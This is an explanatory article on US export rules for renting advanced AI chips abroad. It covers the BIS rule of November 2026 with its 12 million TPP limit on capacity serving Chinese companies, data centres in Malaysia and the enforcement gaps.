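A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. Renting computers this way, known as cloud computing, is an ordinary business. Until November 2026, it was unclear whether American export rules restricted it, and BIS had not enforced them against it.

### A customer who never receives the chip

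A customer who rents accelerators logs in to a data centre's computers, uploads a program and data, and downloads the results. This suits AI training because the computation takes weeks, while transferring the files takes only hours. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-R1, takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, uploading 60 terabytes of training text would take about 13 hours, and downloading the finished model would take about nine minutes. Renting also works for running a finished model, since a signal needs only about 26 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back.

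American export law covers sending an item out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, and transferring it within a foreign country. A renter of computing power does none of these things. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Cloud companies had relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

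Export controls still covered the chips, but the chips went to the data centre, not to the customer renting them. The 2023 rule required licences for advanced chips going to China and more than 40 other places, but not for those going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. A Malaysian company could therefore buy H100s without a licence and rent them to a company in Beijing that could not have bought one.

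A rented chip is in some ways easier to control than a sold one. The owner knows who is paying and can cut the customer off at any time, as the American staff guarding the Cray in New Delhi could. But those staff worked for the manufacturer, while a data centre's owner is paid by the customer it would have to report.

### ByteDance and the Malaysian data centres

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally. Others stayed in those countries and served Chinese customers, which appeared lawful at the time.

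The best-known customer is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* interview of January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said it was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the beginning of 2024. Microsoft and Oracle had built part of it, and Patel thought Oracle's share was probably for ByteDance and similar clients. Much of the rest belonged to ByteDance directly or to other Chinese companies. Patel was describing private contracts from the outside, so the quantities are uncertain.

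Three gigawatts could run about 1.5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at the roughly two kilowatts per chip that its GB200 racks draw. Much of the Malaysian capacity was not for AI or not for Chinese customers. But if a tenth of it held Blackwell chips for Chinese companies, they could use the equivalent of about 370,000 H100s, more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This hypothetical example shows why officials came to worry about renting as much as smuggling.

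Singapore's Megaspeed, the company under investigation for possible diversion, made its money from the same trade.

### The first attempts to restrict renting

BIS's rule of October 2023 required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the entity operated. Companies mostly took this to be about subsidiaries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), written on the day BIS released the rule, describes it as a way to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through their foreign branches. BIS did not say whether a Malaysian company's chip was "for" a Chinese company that rented it.

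The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies had few limits, and countries under an arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Every other country, including Malaysia and Singapore, had a quota, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

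The quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, and a country whose government made security commitments could have up to double that (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s, or about 305 GB200 racks. Those racks would draw some 44 megawatts, about 1.5 per cent of the three gigawatts in Malaysia. Under a separate route, approved large American and allied cloud companies could put up to 7 per cent of their capacity in any one country with a quota, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SIA fire back at US gov's new export restrictions*, which appeared before the rule was published.

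The quotas would have limited renting by limiting the number of chips available. Officials would only have had to add up shipments, without knowing who was using the chips. But a Malaysian hospital or university would have been competing for the same quota as a Chinese AI company renting chips there. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, which would have made it harder to train a model abroad and send it to China.

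Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the rule before it came out. Ned Finkle, who handled government affairs for Nvidia, said it would harm the American economy and help the country's adversaries. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

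BIS replaced its AI Diffusion Rule with a warning that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a sign that the chips might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). This made sellers responsible for suspicious cases but did not restrict ordinary commercial renting.

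Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, argued that controls on physical exports did not apply to the cloud, which gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill in January 2026. The Senate version, sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats, had not become law when BIS acted.

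### The guidance of May 2026

On 31 May 2026 BIS addressed whether the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed too.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that a seller still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even in a country where other customers could receive them freely. BIS added that legitimate data centres could keep using and repairing their existing chips until BIS told them otherwise.

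ByteDance's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy H100s without a licence. The guidance did not address whether ByteDance could rent them from a Malaysian owner.

### The rule of November 2026

The Trump administration had resisted new rules on foreign access to AI technology, according to NPR. That changed during the controversy over Megaspeed. On 16 November, four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, BIS released the rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. It took effect on 19 November and formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule.

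Sellers need a licence to send an advanced chip, or a server that contains one, to any data centre outside the United States if they know that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the controlled chips involved. A company based in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. Russian and Iranian companies are subject to the same limit, but Chinese companies are the main target.

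BIS reviews licence applications to rent chips to Chinese companies case by case, but it still presumes that it will refuse most direct sales to them (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of a licence for renting chips than for buying them.

The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later wants to give a Chinese company more computing power than the limit allows, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within Malaysia. The operator then needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. BIS thus applies a law about goods to a service by regulating what the data centre uses the chips for, as it already did with parts for Chinese supercomputers. WilmerHale points out that the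 rule has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", separate sites that share resources and balance their workloads so that they operate as one. An operator therefore cannot get below the limit simply by spreading the chips among several buildings. The sites can be linked digitally, so they need not be near each other.

Sellers have to find out who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects them to collect the results of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. The checks must also cover customers from outside China that train models for Chinese companies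 or provide models to them (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

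BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their purpose, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt, but the exporter must report each shipment to them to BIS by the first business day of the following month, giving the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore keep importing chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese customers.

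The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", programs that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption by allowing operators serving such systems to continue for only 90 days before they need a licence. The discrepancy matters to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations.

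### From 12 million TPP to 757 H100s

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies without passing the limit of 12,000,000. A 758th would take the total to 12,000,656. The H200 has the same TPP, so the same number applies.

The limit allows fewer chips if they are newer, because each has a higher TPP. Using the TPP figures in the National Law Review, it allows 333 of Nvidia's B200s or 222 of its B300s. Each of Nvidia's GB200 racks has 72 accelerators and a TPP of about 2.6 million, so the limit allows four racks, which need about 580 kilowatts. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts, a threshold about 17 times as high.

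The table shows the earlier limits in the same units. The last row gives the size of the H800 cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024. H800s have the same TPP as H100s.

| | Aggregate TPP, millions | In H100s | In B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, quota for one country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 14,600 |
| Diffusion Rule, licence-free sales to one customer in a year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 500 |
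| November 2026 rule, Chinese companies at one data centre or linked group | 12 | 757 | 222 |
| DeepSeek-V3's training cluster | 32.4 | 2,048 | 600 |

### A limit on the total

The chip limits of 2022 and 2023 restricted the quality of chips but not the quantity. Nvidia could therefore sell the H800, and Huawei could make up for slow chips by connecting 384 of them. A limit on aggregate TPP prevents a renter from making up for slow chips by using more of them, since three slow chips use as much of the allowance as one chip three times as fast. Slowing the links between chips, as Nvidia did for the A800 and H800, does not change the total either.

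The total includes only chips that are individually controlled. A data centre full of unrestricted cards, such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, would apparently not count, although it would be of limited use for training.

The allowance also limits only how much computing power a customer can use at once, not for how long. DeepSeek used 2.79 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3. On 757 H100s that would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, compared with 57 days on its own cluster. A Chinese company could thus train a model of late-2024 standard without anyone needing a licence, if it could wait that long. But 757 chips would be less than 1 per cent of what a company needs to compete with the largest developers, which require hundreds of thousands.

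A fixed total gets stricter over time if AI developers keep using more computing power. The old MTOPS limits became outdated because ordinary desktops overtook them. Desktop users don't need 12 million TPP, so the new limit may last longer.

### Splitting the order

The limit applies to a data centre or a linked group of them, and BIS has set no ceiling on what a Chinese company can rent in total. Most law firms describe the 12 million as the sum of what all Chinese companies receive at the site, while Katten describes it as an amount for one company. On the first reading, a company gains nothing by dividing an order among affiliates that use the same data centre. Even on Katten's reading, an affiliate counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is, and BIS wants exporters to look for companies that restructure or spin off a business to hide a Chinese parent.

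Renting from many unconnected data centres is a more promising way around the rule. A company that wanted 10,000 H100s could get them from 14 data centres that each supplied up to 757. For running a finished model, the 14 would work nearly as well as one, because different chips serve different users and exchange little data. Training one large model is harder, because connections between cities are much slower than the network inside a building. If a customer connected the sites well enough to overcome this, the sites would start to resemble linked data centres. It is unclear whether links that the customer set up without the operators' knowledge would count.

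BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule also limits this strategy. BIS now says that chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. At a data centre with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese company would cross that line at 501 chips, before reaching the new limit of 12 million TPP (757 H100s). In data centres with more than about 1,500 H100s, the TPP limit takes effect first. To stay within both limits, each of the 14 data centres would need about as many chips for other customers as for the Chinese company.

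### A rule that BIS says it always had

BIS maintains that the 2023 rule has always meant this, and it advises companies that have broken it to report themselves. Suppliers may therefore face penalties for selling the chips to a data centre that served mainly Chinese customers in 2024, even though the data centre may have thought its business was legal.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable". The National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing. BIS's position is also hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that the rules did not cover computing services, and with the May guidance that legitimate operators should carry on. A data centre that applies for a licence within the 90 days may have to give BIS evidence that its suppliers broke the older rule.

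Some companies seem to have known about the test before the rule came out. Nvidia told data-centre operators in early November that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would have allowed 49,000 to serve Chinese companies, whereas the new limit is 757 H100s.

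WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law to regulate remote access, but it then issued the rule without one. A court might accept that BIS is regulating the use of hardware, which it has long done, or decide that BIS is regulating a service. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access could strengthen BIS's position if Congress keeps them in the defence bill, depending on the final wording.

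### What a seller can know

Like the supercomputer rule, the November rule depends on the seller's knowledge. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by refusing to look (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). Silicon Graphics, which accepted a Russian weapons laboratory's claim that it was doing environmental science, would have found that much harder to defend under the new rule.

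The presumption applies when a data centre fails to answer, but it does not cover false answers. Alan Hao Hsu got H100s out of the United States by giving Lenovo false information about who would use them. A Chinese company could similarly rent through a broker in a third country whose real owner does not appear in any record. The seller, which would not deal with the broker directly, would have to detect this from documents the data centre had collected.

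Data center operators are better placed to find out who is using their chips. When a customer uses hundreds of accelerators for months, the operator may be able to see who pays the large bills and where the customer's engineers connect from. But BIS has few ways to check what an operator in Jakarta or Johor reports. Its main sanction is to cut off future supplies, which is much less serious for a company that has finished building than for one that still needs chips and spare parts.

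Washington therefore needs help from other governments. BIS intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and says it could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister had said a week earlier that data centres there would have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use. If Malaysia publishes or shares these figures, inspectors could compare a data centre's power use with the number of chips it claims to have.

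### Chips the rule does not cover

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips there have not left the country, so there is no export to license, and the National Law Review concludes that Chinese companies can still rent them under this rule. ByteDance was already a large customer of American cloud companies. The rule may move some Chinese companies' computing from Malaysia to the United States, where American investigators could at least get a court order to see the records.

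Chips without American technology are outside the rule too, but good ones are scarce. Under the foreign direct product rule, a processor TSMC makes in Taiwan remains subject to American export controls even inside a server assembled by a foreign company. The alternative is Chinese chips, such as those in the Ascend 950 clusters that Huawei planned to rent out abroad less than two weeks after the American rule took effect. BIS had warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" its rules, because Huawei may have obtained them illegally, but the warning is unlikely to worry a Chinese customer.

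Renting from Huawei abroad is a limited alternative for now because Huawei is short of chips. Any Ascend chip it installs in Malaysia is one it cannot install in China, so these rentals add nothing to the total computing power available to China and do not make up for losing access to Nvidia chips abroad.

BIS also used the November rule to make it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. Foundries could previously overcome the presumption that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip by confirming its transistor count. BIS removed that option for designers based in China, in most other countries subject to licence requirements, and in the five newly added countries. These designers now generally need to be on a BIS-approved list.

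### Replies from Washington, Beijing and industry

BIS said the rule would stop anyone from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The same day, President Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule.

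Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, thought the controversy around Huang had driven the decision (VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, told the state newspaper Global Times that the rule was hasty and reflected domestic pressure and a struggle between American departments (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The timing supports both accounts, and the conflicting passages on recommender systems look like signs of haste, but none of this shows that the rule will fail.

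China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" on 17 November and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. It argued that the rule broke understandings between the two presidents, who were about to meet in Shenzhen. The Foreign Ministry accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. Beijing objected to limits on renting Nvidia chips abroad while holding back imports of most of the H200s that Washington had approved. The two positions are compatible if Chinese officials want companies to have Nvidia's computing power without building Chinese data centres around it.

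Industry lawyers have focused on the cost of the checks and uncertainty about who needs a licence. BIS has not defined the "significant" computing power that obliges an existing data centre to apply, although it seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. Katten advises lenders to examine a data centre's customers before financing it, which suggests that the rule could affect projects with no Chinese connection. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how linked sites are added up. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the licence deadline for existing data centres. The trade truce between the United States and China also expires in January.
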